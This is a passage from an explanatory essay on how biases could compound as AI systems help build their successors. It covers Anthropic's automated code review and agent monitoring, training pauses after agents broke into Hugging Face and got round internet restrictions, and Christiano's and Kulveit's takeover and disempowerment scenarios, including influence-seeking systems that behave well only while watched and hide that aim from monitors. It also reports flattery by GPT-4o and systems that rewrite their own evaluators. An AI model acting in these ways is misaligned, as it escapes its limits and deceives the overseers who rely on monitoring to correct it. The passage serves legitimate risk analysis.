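Anthropic's code review illustrates the difficulty. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. Anthropic's engineers had written that code, and the reviewer might catch fewer of the bugs that Claude writes, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

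Developers have good records of how ability changes across generations. With each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Comparable records of harmful biases are scarce. Pu and colleagues found that researchers studying systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure concentrate on improvements in ability. They less often check whether the same system still obeys its constraints and whether people can still intervene. The nearest commercial example is the goblin habit in OpenAI's models, but its gain is unknown. The experiments with planted faults and hidden traits don't measure the gain of a naturally occurring bias across full generations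 of commercial models.

Anthropic has warned, according to Tom's Hardware, that the occasional misalignment in current models could become more common and harder to understand as those models build the next generation. The warning is plausible, but it is a company's judgement about its own technology, and no published measurement has yet confirmed it.

### Human review and the pauses of 2026

People still slow the loop down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. If review takes a fifth of the time on a project and AI does everything else instantly, the project gets only five times faster. That limit also slows the growth of any bias, but it gives a company in a hurry a reason to hand the review to AI too.

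Anthropic has already automated most of its monitoring. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. According to Business Today, the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. People therefore see roughly one transcript in every one or two million.

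That could be enough to catch a dramatic fault, if the automated systems rank it highly. Anthropic says the monitoring should also catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. But a slight bias that the monitors share would be much less likely to appear among the 50 cases. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking whether oversight keeps pace with automated research, because benchmarks of ability don't measure this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that outsiders currently depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

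The main reply to the third premise is that humans control releases. Chen, Wang and Qu found that nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey concern systems whose results people audit before deployment. Systems that change without review and rewrite their own evaluators are rare. The survey can't show how common they are inside companies, which publish only part of what they do. Pu and colleagues add that a system able to modify its improvement procedure might also change how people audit it or restore an earlier version.

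Companies also showed in 2026 that they could halt training. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on internet access during training in September, the company stopped that run, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them that involved tools.

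These pauses are evidence that some companies would accept a delay. They are weaker evidence that a company would pause over slow drift, because the best-known ones followed obvious incidents. A bias that grew by 2% a cycle without causing such an incident might never have prompted a pause.

Competition makes a longer pause difficult. A public statement reprinted by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set a common pace. Anthropic has called for a way to slow or pause development worldwide that each party could verify. Until this exists, a company that stops for six months runs the risk that its rivals will continue.

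Competition can also help correct faults, because customers can switch to a rival's model and researchers can compare the two. Both benefits depend on someone noticing the fault. If users enjoy a biased model, as they enjoyed the flattering GPT-4o, competition may reward the bias instead.

### How the harm could become irreversible

A bias that nobody corrects in time can do permanent damage only if the system acting on it has enough power. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a sudden and a gradual way this could happen.

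In the sudden version, training favours systems that seek influence, because they behave well while people are watching in order to gain it. In the gain model, influence-seeking is a bias that raises scores, so selection keeps it. People then come to depend on these systems, and during a crisis such as a war or a large cyberattack, many of the systems fail or stop cooperating at once. Running the same model in many places makes simultaneous failures more likely.

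The main doubts about this version concern the second and fourth premises. Training might not produce a stable desire for influence, and a system that had one would need to hide it from every monitor. It would also need physical resources that people can still refuse to provide. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A worried researcher would reply that refusing might become harder once economies and armed forces relied on AI every day.

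In Christiano's gradual version of catastrophe, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure but make less progress on goals that are hard to measure. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime without preventing any. Each proxy reward looks reasonable at first, but people lose their ability to steer as the institutions built around these proxies grow more complicated, even though no AI has rebelled.

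*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has to take some account of them. If AI replaces that work, the state depends on its citizens less and has less reason to consider them. These effects can reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers.

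This argument needs the fourth premise but hardly needs the first. People could lose influence even if human engineers still designed every model, as long as AI took over enough other work. Correction could then come too late even if voters and officials understood the problem perfectly well, because they might no longer have the means to fix it.

Sceptics can answer that the change would be slow enough to resist. People would still own the companies and vote, and they could tax AI firms or reserve certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these powers would themselves erode. Both sides are extrapolating from history, and no society has yet replaced most human labour, so the strength of this loop remains unknown.

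Values could also become entrenched without anyone losing control of AI in the ordinary sense. Human beliefs change partly because new people replace old ones, as the newcomers did in March's simulation. A model checkpoint doesn't age, and its owner can copy it exactly. If people formed their opinions by consulting such an AI, and its successors learned from those opinions, a present-day moral error might outlast the generation that made it, much as a false belief persists in the lock-in model.

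Saturation offers limited protection, because the harm from a bias can grow even after the bias itself stops growing. Suppose a model wrongly favours its developer in 20% of disputes and never gets worse. In a shopping assistant, that would be a nuisance. But if courts, regulators and newspapers all relied on the same model, the people trying to remove the bias would be getting their evidence and advice from the biased model. Having several independent developers would make this less likely, but only if their models really differed.
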